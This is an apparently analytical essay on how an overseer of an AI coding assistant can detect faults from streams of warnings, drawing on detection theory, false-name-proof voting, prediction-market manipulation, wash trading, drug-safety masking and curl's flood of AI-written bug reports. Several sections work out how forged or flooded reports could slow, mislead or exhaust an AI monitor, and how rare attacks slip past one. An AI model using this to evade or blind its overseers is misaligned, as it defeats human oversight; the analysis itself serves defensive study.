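Real detectors fall well short of the formula. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, Itkin (2026) studied programs that read a language model's output one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time to detect when the model starts making things up. Each token carried an estimated 3.5 units of information, so with one false alarm per 100 tokens, the shortest possible delay is 4.6/3.5, or about 1.3 tokens. The best detectors caught fewer than a third of cases, and took 11 to 13 tokens to do so. When Itkin included the missed cases, the delay was 56 to 66 tokens. The best detector's score captured less than a quarter of the available information. Most of its advantage over a simple baseline came from scoring each token better, and about a quarter came from accumulating evidence over time.

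Faults that show up only occasionally are even harder to detect. Suppose a monitor catches 91% of attacks and flags 1% of harmless actions. If a change made every action an attack, the monitor would need two or three actions to detect the change at one false alarm per 10,000. If the change made one action in 100 an attack, the share of flagged actions would rise only from 1% to 1.9%, and detection would take about 2,800 actions, about 28 of them attacks.

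### Change or noise

These methods assume that the overseer knows what signals look like before and after a change. Usually it has to work out from the signals whether anything has changed. Neuroscientists who study learning have examined this problem closely, because people and animals face it too. They distinguish volatility, which is how fast the true state changes, from noise, which is how far observations scatter around that state.

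Piray and Daw (2021), in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity*, start from the Kalman filter, the standard method for tracking a moving quantity from noisy observations. Each new observation closes a share α of the gap between itself and the current estimate:

α = (w + v)/(w + v + s),

where w is the variance of the current estimate, v is the volatility and s is the noise. More volatility raises α, because the old estimate is more likely to be out of date. More noise lowers it.

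If v is zero and the learner starts with no idea of the answer, α goes 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, which is the 1/n rule for averages. If v is above zero, α levels off, at about the square root of v/s when v is small compared with s. A rule whose responsiveness keeps falling towards zero is therefore correct only if the quantity being tracked never changes. A single yes-or-no report has a standard deviation of up to 50 percentage points, so if the true failure rate drifts by about half a point between reports, α levels off near 1/100. An overseer tracking that rate should become less responsive over roughly the first hundred reports, and its responsiveness should then stay steady.

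People rightly give new evidence more weight when the world changes faster. In *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world* (2007), Behrens, Woolrich and colleagues had 18 people choose repeatedly between a blue and a green rectangle. In the stable phase, blue was correct 75% of the time. In the volatile phase, the better colour was correct 80% of the time but switched every 30 or 40 trials. New outcomes influenced people's choices more in the volatile phase, and the increase was about the same as an ideal Bayesian learner's would have been.

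Adjusting to noise seems to be harder. In *Humans adapt rationally to approximate estimates of uncertainty*, Pulcu and Browning (2025) varied volatility and noise separately for 70 people. Participants learned faster when volatility was high but showed no consistent response to noise. A model with only coarse estimates of both quantities behaved in much the same way, because it often classified noise as volatility. Fang and Piray (2026) ran a larger experiment, with 2,532 people, in *Dissociating volatility and stochasticity reveals transdiagnostic computational signatures of psychopathology*. On average, participants learned more slowly when noise was high. The cover story attributed volatility to a bird's movements and noise to the wind, which may have made the two easier to tell apart. Even so, 349 people clearly reacted to noise as if it were volatility, and 315 did the reverse.

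An overseer faces the same difficulty when warnings surge. Suppose complaints about the coding assistant triple in a week. The latest update may have made it worse, in which case the overseer should trust recent reports over old ones. Or the assistant may be no different, and a popular post has prompted people to report problems they used to ignore. There may also simply be three times as many users, so that the rate of failure hasn't moved at all. (Someone may also have faked the surge.)

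Piray and Daw point out that volatility and noise both make observations more variable but leave different patterns over time. If the true state has moved, the next observation will probably be unusual in the same direction, whereas if an unusual observation was only noise, the next one is likely to be closer to normal. An overseer could therefore wait to see whether the surge lasts, though this would mean a longer delay.

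The clue works only if the noise in one report is unrelated to the noise in the next. This assumption fails when complaints copy one another. A viral post, for example, can produce a week of similar reports that look just like a lasting change in the assistant. The Bayesian market maker's repair has the same weakness, because it treats any sufficiently one-sided run of signals as evidence that the value may have changed. An overseer that used it without checking for repetition would respond most strongly when its signals were least independent.

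Rerunning a fixed set of tasks is a better way to find out, because the result doesn't depend on who the users are, what they ask for or how readily they complain. If the assistant fails these tasks no more often than before, the surge probably has some other cause, though the tasks may miss a fault that appears only in new uses. The overseer also has to mark the tasks the same way each time. *MOSS* (2026), which describes a monitoring system for search and recommendation, warns that a provider can replace the AI model acting as judge without notice. The system therefore records the judge, the average score and the share of alerts on every run, and compares them with earlier runs.

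## What it costs to fake volume

A surge of complaints can also come from one person with a thousand accounts. How much an overseer should worry about this depends mostly on what each extra account or report costs to produce.

Computer scientists call accounts that look separate but belong to one party Sybil identities. Douceur described the danger they pose to peer-to-peer networks, in which computers work together without a central manager, in *The Sybil Attack* (2002). Many such networks guard against a faulty machine by relying on several machines. If one machine can pose as many, it can control a large part of the network, and the safeguard fails. Douceur showed that without a central authority to certify identities, this attack is always possible except under extreme and unrealistic assumptions about how equal the participants' resources are and how well they coordinate.

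An AI company issues its users' accounts, so it is a central authority for them. It can limit fake identities better than a peer-to-peer network can, but only if a second account is hard to get. A public complaint form with no login gives the company no accounts to check.

### When extra votes are free

Conitzer (2007), in *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules*, studied voting when nobody knows who is behind each vote. He looked for rules that treat all alternatives equally (neutrality) and under which nobody gains by casting extra votes or by not voting. Very few rules qualify. With two alternatives, the most responsive of them picks the alternative everyone votes for, if there is one, and otherwise tosses a coin. The others do the same but sometimes ignore the votes and choose at random. With more than two alternatives, the rule first draws a pair at random and then applies the same test to that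 pair.

Suppose users are voting on whether to withdraw the coding assistant, and there is one vote on each side when a second vote for withdrawal arrives. If it comes from the first voter under a false name, it must not raise the chance of withdrawal, or the voter would gain from the fraud. If it comes from a new voter who also wants withdrawal, it must not lower that chance, or the new voter would have done better not to vote. The count is the same in both cases, so the second vote must change nothing, and the same reasoning applies to every later vote. With two alternatives, any count with at least one vote on each side must therefore give the same result as one vote each, which neutrality fixes at 50:50, even if the count is a hundred to one.

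*On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation* (Bonifacio and Fioravanti, 2025) shows that it doesn't help much to guard only against the simplest fraud, in which someone casts the same vote repeatedly. Under this weaker requirement, repeated votes still can't change the result, and no neutral rule that avoids chance can both meet the requirement and give everyone a reason to vote.

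Without neutrality, some rules can resist both repeated votes and lying about preferences. Bonifacio and Fioravanti describe a 2024 result by Fioravanti and Massó about choosing a set of objects, when each voter's opinion of one object doesn't depend on which others are chosen. The rules that resist both, while leaving every outcome possible, choose an object either when at least one voter supports it or only when all voters do. An overseer could use either rule to decide which of the assistant's permissions to switch off. Copies of a report would then have no effect, but one liar could switch a permission off under the single-vote rule or keep it on under the unanimous rule.

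Even this fails if a user's opinion on one permission depends on another, as when a user would switch off either file deletion or network access but not both. Bonifacio and Fioravanti proved that if voters may hold any preferences of this kind, no rule can at once resist repeated votes, encourage participation, leave every outcome possible, treat the objects alike and depend only on each voter's favourite combination.

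### When extra votes cost something

A small cost changes the picture. Wagman and Conitzer, in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting*, let each person vote once for free and charged c for every further vote, where c is a fraction of what the voter would gain from winning. When both sides have at least one vote, their best rule picks the side that is ahead with probability

1/2 + c × lead,

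up to a maximum of 1. (A unanimous vote still wins outright.) Each extra vote raises a side's chance by at most c, so it is never worth more to the voter than it costs. No other neutral rule that meets the conditions ever gives the leading side a better chance.

With c = 0.1, an option that leads by five votes is certain to win. If each of n voters is equally likely to favor either option, the lead is typically around √n, so in a large electorate it will nearly always exceed five. The formula implies that the rule departs from the majority's choice about 9% of the time with 101 such voters, 4% with 501 and 1% with 10,001. Wagman and Conitzer proved that the rule's probability of picking the majority winner approaches 1 as the number of voters grows.

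The theorem needs only a lower limit on c, but that limit has to hold for whoever has the most to gain. If an extra account costs $1 and a competitor would make $1 million from the assistant's withdrawal, c is one in a million. With 6,000 votes against 4,000, the rule would then pick the larger side with a probability of only 50.2%, and it would need a lead of 500,000 votes to pick that side with certainty. Wagman and Conitzer (2014), in *False-name-proof voting with costs over two alternatives*, extended the analysis to arbitrary costs of extra identities, but counting still works poorly when accounts are cheap and the stakes are high.

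The problem is much worse when voters act as a group. In one of the 2008 paper's examples, c, the cost of an extra vote, is 0.15, and two people on each side have voted honestly. If the two who favour A each buy one more vote, the count becomes four to two and A's chance of winning rises from 50% to 80%. Each of them gains 0.30 at a cost of 0.15. Neither would have bought a vote alone, because the gain would have been 0.15, the same as the cost.

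To stop this, the rule must allow for k supporters sharing the cost of one more vote, which brings the price down to c/k each. The next vote can then add no more than c/k to the side's chance. These amounts add up to approximately

c × ln(larger count / smaller count),

which depends on the ratio of the two counts and not on the lead. With c = 0.1, the larger side's chance is 54% at 60 votes to 40, and still 54% at 6,000 to 4,000. The averaging rule for overseers also looks only at shares, and here the same feature appears for a different reason, as a defence against people who club together.

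The defence often overrules the majority. Wagman and Conitzer proved that when support for each side is somewhere between a third and two-thirds, the group-proof rule picks the minority's choice at least 40% of the time with c = 0.1, and at least 49% of the time with c = 0.01, however many people vote.

### How an overseer differs from an election

An overseer has to determine whether the assistant has a fault, and most of its reporters can be wrong about that. Discarding votes in an election needs a strong justification because each voter has a claim to be counted, but nobody has a claim to influence an overseer's belief. The overseer can ignore a report, check it against the command log, or give it more weight than ten thousand others. It also doesn't need to toss a coin, because it can leave its probability unchanged.

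Neutrality is also less attractive to an overseer. Voters' choices deserve equal treatment, but wrongly withdrawing a sound assistant may do far more or far less harm than wrongly keeping a dangerous one. A rule of investigating after a single credible warning is sensible if investigating takes few resources.

The voting theorems are also meant to remove any incentive to cheat. An overseer can tolerate cheating if it accounts for the possibility when it updates. Suppose it thinks there is a 10% chance that the assistant has a fault, and then 1,000 warnings arrive in a week. Genuine users have a 50% chance of sending that many if the fault exists, and almost no chance if it doesn't. But someone might also forge 1,000 warnings, and is equally likely to do so whether or not the fault exists.

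If the chance of forgery is 10%, the overseer would see the warnings 55% of the time with the fault and 10% of the time without it. The likelihood ratio is 5.5, so the overseer's belief should rise from 10% to 38%. If the chance of forgery is 1%, the ratio is about 50 and the belief should rise to 85%. Ten thousand warnings would justify no larger increase if they were just as easy to forge. The fixed rule with b = 10 would instead add 100 to the log-odds for the first thousand warnings.

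So the value of a large count depends on how likely someone is to fake it, and cost matters because it makes faking less likely. This applies Wagman and Conitzer's result to the overseer, but without their guarantee, because a sufficiently motivated sender may fake the evidence despite the cost.

### Paying to move a price

Extra accounts give no advantage in a market that charges for influence. Under Hanson's rule, the total charge depends only on the starting and ending prices, so one account that buys 22 contracts pays the same total as 22 accounts that buy one each.

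Abernethy and colleagues proved a similar result for volume-parameterised markets, where prices also depend on how much has been traded. If the cost function rises with volume, splitting a trade never makes it cheaper. Splitting a purchase into smaller ones of the same contract adds the same total volume, so it costs the same. A detour, such as buying too many contracts and selling some back, adds more volume and costs more.

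We can also work out what it costs to buy a belief. For a yes-or-no question, Hanson's cost function is equal to q₂ − b ln(1 − p), where p is the price of the fault contract and q₂ is the number of contracts that traders hold on the other side. Buying fault contracts leaves q₂ alone, so moving the price from p to p′ costs

b ln((1 − p)/(1 − p′)).

With b = 10, going from 50% to 90% costs 10 ln 5, or $16.10. Going from 90% to 99% costs another $23, as does each further tenfold cut in the remaining doubt.

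The $16.10 buys about 22 contracts. If the fault is real, they pay $22 and the manipulator makes about $5.90. If there is no fault, the manipulator loses all $16.10. When the true probability is 50%, the expected loss is about $5.10, and the manipulator can expect to lose that much again each time other traders push the price back to 50% and it has to be moved again. A manipulator who happens to be right makes money and also makes the price more accurate.

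All these amounts are proportional to b, so the same move costs $1,609 at b = 1,000. This higher cost is the main security argument for letting liquidity grow in a busy market.

### Paying to make a price harder to move

In a balanced flood, an attacker buys equal numbers of both contracts to raise b in a volume-adaptive market maker. Under the liquidity-sensitive rule of Othman and colleagues, b is α times the number of contracts sold. The cost of such a flood is derived from their cost function, not quoted from their paper.

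If traders hold x contracts on each side, both terms inside the logarithm are e^(x/b), and the cost function becomes

C = b ln(2e^(x/b)) = x + b ln 2.

Buying n more pairs raises x by n, so the flooder pays n dollars plus ln 2 times the increase in b. Each pair pays $1 whether or not there is a fault, so the flooder gets the n dollars back when the market settles. The net cost is ln 2 dollars, or about 69 cents, for each unit added to b, whatever the value of α.

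Raising b from 10 to 1,000 therefore costs 990 × 0.693, or about $686. With α = 0.1, the flooder buys 4,950 pairs, pays about $5,636 and later gets $4,950 back. A sponsor of Hanson's market would also have to risk losing another $686 to provide the same extra liquidity.

The same reasoning applies to the perspective market of Abernethy and colleagues if it is built on Hanson's rule. A trader who starts from an even state, buys and sells, and ends with no contracts leaves the price at 50%, but pays ln 2 for each unit by which b rose, plus any increase in the market's fee. The flood therefore costs at least $686 there too. The amount of trading can be very different, because b may grow more slowly than volume.

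The table compares the attacks, with α = 0.1 for the liquidity-sensitive rule. All of them start from a belief of 50%.

| Attack | Contracts or reports needed | Cost in a market |
|---|---|---|
| Move a fixed rule with b = 10 to 90% | 22 | $16.10 |
| Move the averaging rule to 90% after 100 signals | 28 | $22.60 |
| Move the averaging rule to 90% after 10,000 signals | 2,816 | $2,258 |
| Raise b from 10 to 1,000 under the averaging rule | 9,900 | $686 |
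| Raise b from 10 to 1,000 under the square-root rule | 999,900 | at least $686 |

(The costs of moving a belief are what the trader pays up front, and the costs of raising b are net of what the pairs pay back.)

For $686, then, someone could make the averaging rule require 2,816 warnings instead of 28 to move from 50% to 90%. In a market, this may not stop traders with good information and enough money. Traders who know that the fault is real would need $2,258 instead of $22.60 to push the price to 90%, but they would also make about $560 instead of $5.60. Higher liquidity lets traders earn more by correcting a wrong price, but it hurts those who know something and can't afford to act on it.

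A balanced flood is hard to undo, though. When someone pushes a price too high, others can profit by pushing it back down. A balanced flood leaves the price no more wrong than before, so nobody gains by reversing the flood, and volume never falls.

Neither kind of cost applies when an overseer receives free reports. The sender risks no money, and users with a genuine warning get no larger reward for overcoming the forged reports. Twenty-two forged warnings move a fixed-rule overseer from 50% to 90%, and 9,900 forged reports, half of them all-clears, make an averaging overseer a hundred times harder to move. The square-root rule offers some protection because it takes about a million reports to make an overseer using it a hundred times harder to move, but a program may have little difficulty sending that many.

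Charging for each report would restore some of the difference. At $1 per report, moving the fixed rule would cost $22 and silencing the averaging rule would cost $9,900. But an averaging overseer that had received only 100 signals could still be attacked for $28.

### An experiment on 817 markets

The calculations above show what it costs to move a price once. Whether the price stays there depends on other traders, and many researchers had expected them to undo any manipulation quickly. In *How manipulable are prediction markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) tested this on Manifold, which then had around 10,000 active users. Its traders use a play currency, which at the time they could donate to charity at 100 units to the dollar.

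Between December 2023 and April 2024, Rasooly and Rozzi randomly assigned 817 markets to three groups. They bought in the first group until the price rose by 5 percentage points, bet the other way in the second until it fell by 5 points, and left the third alone. They excluded any market that would have cost more than 200 units to move by 5 points, so each manipulation cost at most $2. They then recorded prices every hour for 30 days and once more after 60 days.

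The bets opened a 10-point gap between the first two groups. The gap was still about 7.5 points after a week, 6.9 after 30 days and 5.6 after 60, all clearly distinguishable from zero. Other traders undid a quarter of the manipulation in the first week but only another 6% over the next three weeks.

Rasooly and Rozzi's model offers an explanation. Traders who think the price is too high bet against it, but they have limited money and are averse to risk. Some may also treat the new price as evidence and revise their beliefs towards it. In their simulations, 11 traders who did not treat the price as evidence reversed only about 40% of a shock, and traders who fully accepted the price reversed none of it.

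The table shows the share of the shock that other traders reversed within a week, which was larger in some markets than in others. For each measure of size or activity, the first column contains the markets at or above the median. More than half the markets had no trades in the day before the bet, so the row for that day's trading compares markets with some trades to markets with none.

| Market characteristic | Reversal with more of it | Reversal with less of it | p-value of the difference |
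|---|---|---|---|
| Number of traders | 33% | 17% | 0.056 |
| Volume in the last 24 hours | 51% | 19% | 0.041 |
| Total volume | 31% | 19% | 0.191 |
| Number of comments | 31% | 16% | 0.071 |
| Same question on Metaculus, another forecasting site | 47% | 23% | 0.096 |

The differences all point the way the model predicted, but the statistical evidence is weak. Only the difference for recent volume passes the usual 5% threshold, and with five comparisons even that one could easily be luck. Rasooly and Rozzi also didn't assign these characteristics at random, so a market with more traders may differ from others in ways that matter more.

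A volume-adaptive rule relies on total volume, which had the weakest evidence of the five. The evidence for recent activity was stronger. A price is plausibly safer when people are watching it now than when many people traded it last year, but the experiment didn't test whether recent volume predicts resistance better than total volume does.

In a follow-up, Rasooly and Rozzi moved prices by 4 points in 110 Manifold markets, at an average cost of $15.72 per market. These markets used a currency that traders could redeem at about one to the dollar. The gap shrank substantially over the following days, but on every day they recorded, prices were still higher in the markets they had pushed up. Among markets with recent trade, reversal was broadly similar with real money (43%) and play money (51%).

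Earlier work had found much less lasting damage. Rasooly and Rozzi describe a 1998 experiment by Camerer, who placed large bets on particular horses and saw the effect vanish within about 20 minutes. But Camerer cancelled the bets after roughly 12 minutes, and a horse race is soon decided. Questions about AI safety are more like the slow Manifold markets, which take longer to resolve.

Manifold's results don't show how a very large market would respond. Rasooly and Rozzi suggest that a 5-point shock might last even longer there, because it would cost more to undo and would look more like the work of a well-informed trader. The effect of forged reports on an overseer would probably fade more slowly than the 25% reversal in a week on Manifold, because Manifold's traders could profit by correcting the price and the coding assistant's users have no such reward. Forged reports may keep their full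 effect until someone at the company finds and removes them.

### Wash trading on Polymarket

The best evidence that people will fake volume when it is cheap comes from Polymarket, a large cryptocurrency-based prediction market. In wash trading, people trade with themselves or with partners to raise volume without changing anyone's overall position. *Network-Based Detection of Wash Trading* (Sirolly, Ma and colleagues, 2026) analysed every Polymarket trade from November 2022 to October 2025. It classified nearly 25% of the volume as likely wash trading and flagged 14% of the 1.26 million wallets that had ever traded.

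The method first scores each wallet on how consistently it closes the positions it opens. Honest market makers also do this, so a high initial score is weak evidence of wash trading. The method then repeatedly adjusts each wallet's score towards the scores of the wallets it trades with. A market maker who trades with the general public ends up with a lower score, while wallets that open and close positions mostly with one another keep high scores. The method counts trades between high-scoring wallets as likely wash trades. Older methods missed much of this activity because they looked for closed loops, in which the contracts return to the wallet where they started.

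The share of fake volume varied widely over time and between markets. It reached nearly 60% of weekly volume in December 2024, fell below 5% by May 2025 and was back at about 20% in early October. Over the whole period, it was 45% in sports markets, 17% in election markets and 3% in crypto markets. Sirolly and colleagues estimated that 95% of the volume in election markets was fake in one week of March 2025.

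These are estimates, because nobody has a list of proven wash trades to test the method against. Shared display names and transfers of money between wallets support them, and the method identified self-contained clusters of up to tens of thousands of wallets. Just before the US presidential election, Fortune (2024) reported a rougher analysis by the research firm Chaos Labs, which estimated that wash trading made up around a third of volume in the presidential market. Both figures are large, though they cover different periods and use different methods.

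Sirolly and colleagues give three reasons why wash trading was attractive. Polymarket didn't check identities, it charged no transaction fees, and traders expected it to launch a cryptocurrency token and give some away to active users. Traders therefore probably created most of the fake volume to earn a reward they expected to depend on volume, not to move prices.

This was so much cheaper than the $686 flood because there were no fees. An automated market maker is the other party to every trade, so flooding it means paying its spread each time. Polymarket instead matches traders' orders with one another, so a person with two wallets can trade between them and keep the money. The main risk is that a stranger takes the order first, and Sirolly and colleagues found that clusters of wash traders typically lost money overall.

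Polymarket doesn't set prices by a volume-adaptive rule, so the fake trades didn't directly make its prices slower to move, but under such a rule they would have. If 25% of all recorded volume is fake, a b proportional to volume is a third too high. In a market whose volume is 95% fake, b is 20 times what it should be, so an honest trader would have a twentieth of the intended influence. Yash Kanoria, who co-wrote the paper, told Fortune (2025) that wash trading "doesn't add liquidity or information to the market". With a volume-adaptive market maker, it would add liquidity, making prices respond less to honest trades.

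Fake volume can also direct attention. Polymarket's home page ranks markets by 24-hour volume by default, so wash trading can push a market to the top. An overseer that investigates the most-reported problems first has the same weakness, even if the number of reports never affects its beliefs.

Volume can also mislead without wash trading. Slashdot's *Over $600 Million In Polymarket Election Trades Took Place After Races Ended* (2026) quotes a Wired report on one example. Some of those traders may have had an ordinary reason, such as selling a nearly certain winner to free up cash, but their trades give little evidence of who was going to win.

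To reduce the influence of wash trading, *The Favorite-Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets* (2026) excludes purchases by wallets whose trading is concentrated among a few others. It squares the share of trading that a wallet does with each partner, adds up the squares, and excludes buyers that score 0.5 or more. A wallet that trades equally with two others scores exactly 0.5. This filter probably catches the simplest cases, but it would miss ten wallets under one owner that trade evenly among themselves, because each has nine partners and scores only 0.11.

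Counting wallets instead of trades is no safer when new wallets are free. *Market Attention and Information Quality in On-Chain Prediction Markets* (2026) uses the number of wallets in a market as part of its measure of attention, and studies Polymarket partly because such counts are available there. Users can't be counted this way on Kalshi, a regulated US exchange with $24.4 billion of trade between January 2024 and March 2026, because its trade data contain no user identifiers.

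Kalshi has also faced accusations, though they concern its perpetual futures (contracts that track a cryptocurrency's price and never expire), not its prediction markets. In a September reply, Kalshi (2026) wrote that its system blocks people from trading with themselves, and that it bans trading with a partner and watches for it. It argued that the disputed trades were genuine because hundreds of distinct traders had consistently profited at one market maker's expense, whereas wash trading should leave neither side better off. It also said that it pays market makers a flat fee for keeping offers open, so they have no reason to inflate volume.

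Consistent winners and losers are decent evidence against wash trading if the accounts belong to different people. If one party owned both the winning and losing accounts, its gains and losses would cancel out, so the argument depends on Kalshi knowing who its customers are. An AI company would likewise have to check its account records to learn how many people had sent the warnings it received.

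## What floods have done to reporting systems

Reports can flood a system without an attacker or fake accounts. Patients who have seen a news story, programmers with a new AI tool and banks that fear a fine have all sent reports in enormous numbers, usually for understandable reasons. The systems that received them are a rough precedent for an AI overseer, although their operators have rarely measured how many real warnings they missed.

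### Drug reports that hide one another

Medicines regulators collect reports of suspected side effects from doctors, patients and manufacturers. The databases don't show how many people took each drug, so a popular drug collects more reports than a rare one even if both are equally safe. Statisticians therefore compare proportions. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) for a drug and an event, such as liver failure, is

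PRR = [a/(a + b)] / [c/(c + d)].

Here a is the number of reports on the drug that name the event, and b is the number that name other events. The corresponding counts for all other drugs are c and d.

Suppose 20 of 1,000 reports on a drug name liver failure, compared with 100 of 100,000 reports on other drugs. The shares are 2% and 0.1%, so the ratio is 20. Evans, Waller and Davis (2001), in *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation from spontaneous adverse drug reaction reports*, flagged a drug and reaction if the pair had at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2, and a chi-squared value (a measure of how poorly chance explains the excess) of at least 4. For 15 drugs new to the UK market, this method produced 481 flags. About 70% were known side effects, 13% probably came from the patients' underlying illness, and 17% needed further evaluation. A high ratio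 therefore gives reviewers a reason to investigate, but they still have to decide what it means.

Like the averaging rule, the PRR depends on shares, not totals. But it also compares each drug with all the others, so reports that never mention a drug can change its score.

| Change to the database | Share for this drug | Share for other drugs | PRR |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | 0.1% | 20 |
| 100 times as many reports of every kind | 2% | 0.1% | 20 |
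| 9,000 more reports of other events on this drug | 0.2% | 0.1% | 2 |
| 10,000 more reports of liver failure on another drug | 2% | 9.2% | 0.22 |

The last row shows masking. Patients on the first drug are in as much danger as before, but the drug now appears to cause less liver failure than average. About 910 such reports are enough to bring the ratio below 2. An overseer would have the same weakness if it judged the coding assistant by its share of file-deletion complaints relative to that of rival products. One rival with a widely reported deletion bug could make the assistant look better than average.

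Statisticians can undo masking by recalculating the ratio without the other drug's reports, which restores it to 20, but they first have to suspect that masking has occurred. Maignen, Hauben and colleagues (2014) searched for it in the European Union's database and in one belonging to the drug company Pfizer. They concluded that substantial masking was rare and mostly affected reactions that people seldom report. This may be because it takes fewer reports to mask those reactions. If an event makes up 4 of 2,000 reports on one drug and 10 of 100,000 on the others, the ratio is again 20, but about 90 reports of it on another drug are enough to hide the signal. Warnings about unusual harms are therefore the most at risk. Nobody appears to have measured how many patients took a dangerous drug for longer because of masking.

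Publicity can also produce a flood. In *Thyroxine* (2009), Faasse, Cundy and Petrie described a case in New Zealand where a manufacturer changed the inactive ingredients of a thyroid medicine but kept the active ingredient the same. The regulator had received 14 reports of side effects in about 30 years, then received more than 1,400 in 18 months. Faasse and colleagues later found that after television coverage, reports rose for the symptoms the programmes had mentioned. The reports came from real patients, and some may have had real trouble with the new tablets, but news coverage had given them a shared reason to notice and report certain symptoms. Counting the reports as 1,400 independent warnings would have greatly overstated the evidence.

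Drug-safety statisticians have a good defence against the opposite problem, which is having too few reports. The Uppsala Monitoring Centre, which runs the World Health Organization's database, compares the observed number of reports, O, with the number expected if the drug were typical, E. Its measure is

IC = log₂[(O + ½)/(E + ½)].

The added halves are a form of shrinkage, which pulls estimates based on little data towards "nothing unusual". One report where 0.01 were expected gives a raw ratio of 100 but a shrunken ratio of only 2.9. With 100 reports where one was expected, the raw ratio is again 100, but the shrunken ratio is 67. The halves steady the ratio when there are few reports, just as the imaginary contracts steady a volume-adaptive rule at the start, but they don't protect against a flood. In the masking example, about 91 liver-failure reports are expected for the first drug,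 so adding a half makes little difference and the shrunken ratio is still 0.22.

### Bug reports that were false, and then true

Curl, a free program for transferring data over the internet, has billions of installations and a small team of maintainers. From April 2019 it ran a bug bounty, which paid people for reporting security flaws. The bounty led to 87 confirmed flaws and over $100,000 in rewards, according to *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) by Daniel Stenberg, who leads the project. For years, more than 15% of reports were correct. In 2025 the share fell below 5% as people began sending in whatever their AI tools produced. One report, which Stenberg later examined in a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports* (2026), described a function that didn't exist and a crash that never happened.

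In September 2025, curl was getting three or four reports a week, according to Stenberg's *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (2025), far fewer than a company with 10,000 positives a week. But a team of seven took anywhere from a few hours to several days to assess each report, and by then most of that work was being wasted.

Curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026. Stenberg considered charging a small fee for each report instead, which would have made floods more expensive. He rejected the idea because collecting payments from around the world would have created more work, and a fee would have deterred some people who had found real flaws. He suspected that the bounty caused much of curl's trouble, since people could earn money from a lucky guess and lost little if they were wrong. That can't be the whole explanation, because Ruby, Node and Rails also paid bounties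 and saw no meaningful rise in reports over the same year.

In a post quoted in Willison's *The pressure* (2026), Stenberg wrote that by May curl was receiving more than one report a day, double the 2025 rate, but that the reports were much better than before. In October, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* (2026) that invented reports had practically disappeared since the spring. Curl had received hundreds of reports in the preceding months, and although all of them involved AI to some extent, they were typically accurate. Ending the bounty may have discouraged the worst senders, but AI tools were also improving, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

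A flood of accurate reports turned out to be harder to handle. A maintainer can quickly reject a report about an invented function, but with a plausible report, someone has to work out whether the problem is real, whether an attacker could use it and how serious it is. In late October, Stenberg's newsletter *Daniel's week* (2026) mentioned about ten new reports a day over a weekend and the days that followed. If each takes eight person-hours to assess, four reports a week take 32 hours and seventy take 560, or 80 hours a week for each of seven people.

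### When nobody has time to check

A flood of reports can exhaust an overseer's attention, which is a different harm from making its beliefs too strong or too slow to change. The sender can cause this harm even if the overseer is sure that every report is false, because each one still takes time to dismiss.

Suppose a team can check 20 reports a week and 70 arrive. After four weeks, 200 reports are waiting, and if the team takes them in order, a new warning waits ten weeks to be read. If the team chooses reports at random instead, more than two-thirds are never read. A better updating rule can't help either. Both fixed and volume-adaptive rules determine how far an overseer's beliefs should move once it knows how strong a signal is as evidence. Finding that out often requires someone to read the report, and even a quick check of the assistant's command log takes someone's time.

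Curl's maintainers tried several ways of protecting their time. The boldest was to take no vulnerability reports at all in July 2026. Stenberg (2026) called it possibly the project's best decision in a long while. The maintainers rested, returned to neglected work and had no emergencies. One report reached Stenberg's private email, and Stenberg ignored it. When the month ended, Stenberg didn't know whether attackers had gained from the pause, though it would have been a surprise. Like the silence of a classifier that is switched off, the quiet month is no evidence either way. (No paying customer seemed worried, but customers were in no position to know.)

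A longer pause could have held up an important report that autumn. curl rated the reported flaw HIGH, the second most serious of its four levels, and had published only two flaws at that level since 2021. The team picked the report out from the others, shortened its release cycle to get the fix out sooner, and shipped the new version on October 14. According to Stenberg's newsletter of October 9, 2026, 24 confirmed flaws were waiting for that release, a record for the project. At least one important warning therefore got through a very large flood, but it is unknown whether others are still waiting or never arrived because their finders gave up.

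From October 26, curl asked people to report LOW and MEDIUM flaws in public and kept reports of the two higher levels private. Stenberg explained in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026) that more than 90% of past submissions could quickly be judged below HIGH. Outsiders can now help assess the public reports, but attackers can also read them and have slightly longer to exploit the flaws. The sorting depends on senders not understating serious flaws, and Stenberg says such understatement is basically unheard of. This is reassuring about people who want credit for a discovery, but less so for an AI overseer if the people choosing the category work for the developer.

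Curl also raised the standard that a report must meet to count as a vulnerability. The effect was visible in November, when Anthropic's free scanning service for open-source software sent 45 claimed vulnerabilities in a single email. As Stenberg reported in *curl on OSS-Scanner* (2026), the maintainers reached these verdicts:

| Verdict | Reports | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Vulnerability, all rated LOW | 5 | 11% |
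| Ordinary bug | 36 | 80% |
| Not a bug | 3 | 7% |
| Completely wrong | 1 | 2% |

These reports were accurate in that 41 of the 45 identified something to fix, but they were poor security warnings, because only five described security flaws, all of them minor. That 11% isn't directly comparable with the rates from earlier years, because curl had changed what it counted as a vulnerability. Two weeks after the email, 11 of the bugs still had no fix, and nobody had analysed a further 23 ordinary bugs that came with it.

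The completely wrong report shows why attention matters. It had the issue backwards, and its suggested fix would have created the weakness it was meant to remove. A team that was too tired to read carefully, and that accepted patches because most earlier ones had been fine, could have made curl less safe by applying this one.

Like a volume-adaptive overseer, curl's maintainers now expect more from a report when reports are plentiful. However, the higher standard concerns whether a flaw could hurt real users. A report that shows how an attacker could take over a computer meets that standard as easily after a thousand trivial reports as before them, provided someone reads it.

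### When the platforms stepped back

The flood of reports also affected projects that had not received one themselves. HackerOne, a bug-bounty company, operates the Internet Bug Bounty, a pooled fund that had paid out more than $1.5 million since 2012. The fund stopped taking submissions in spring 2026. Slashdot's *Internet Bug Bounty Pauses Payouts, Citing 'Expanding Discovery' From AI-Assisted Research* quotes HackerOne's explanation that AI had changed the balance between finding flaws and the capacity to fix them. The fund had spent 80% of its money on discoveries and 20% on repairs.

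Node.js, software for running JavaScript on servers, had relied on that fund since 2016. The project paused its own bounty, as it announced in *Security Bug Bounty Program Paused Due to Loss of Funding*. Node was one of the projects whose report numbers had stayed flat while curl's rose, so its researchers lost their rewards because of a problem that other projects had. Some may have stopped looking for flaws in Node as a result, but that loss would be very hard to count because a flaw that nobody looks for leaves no record.

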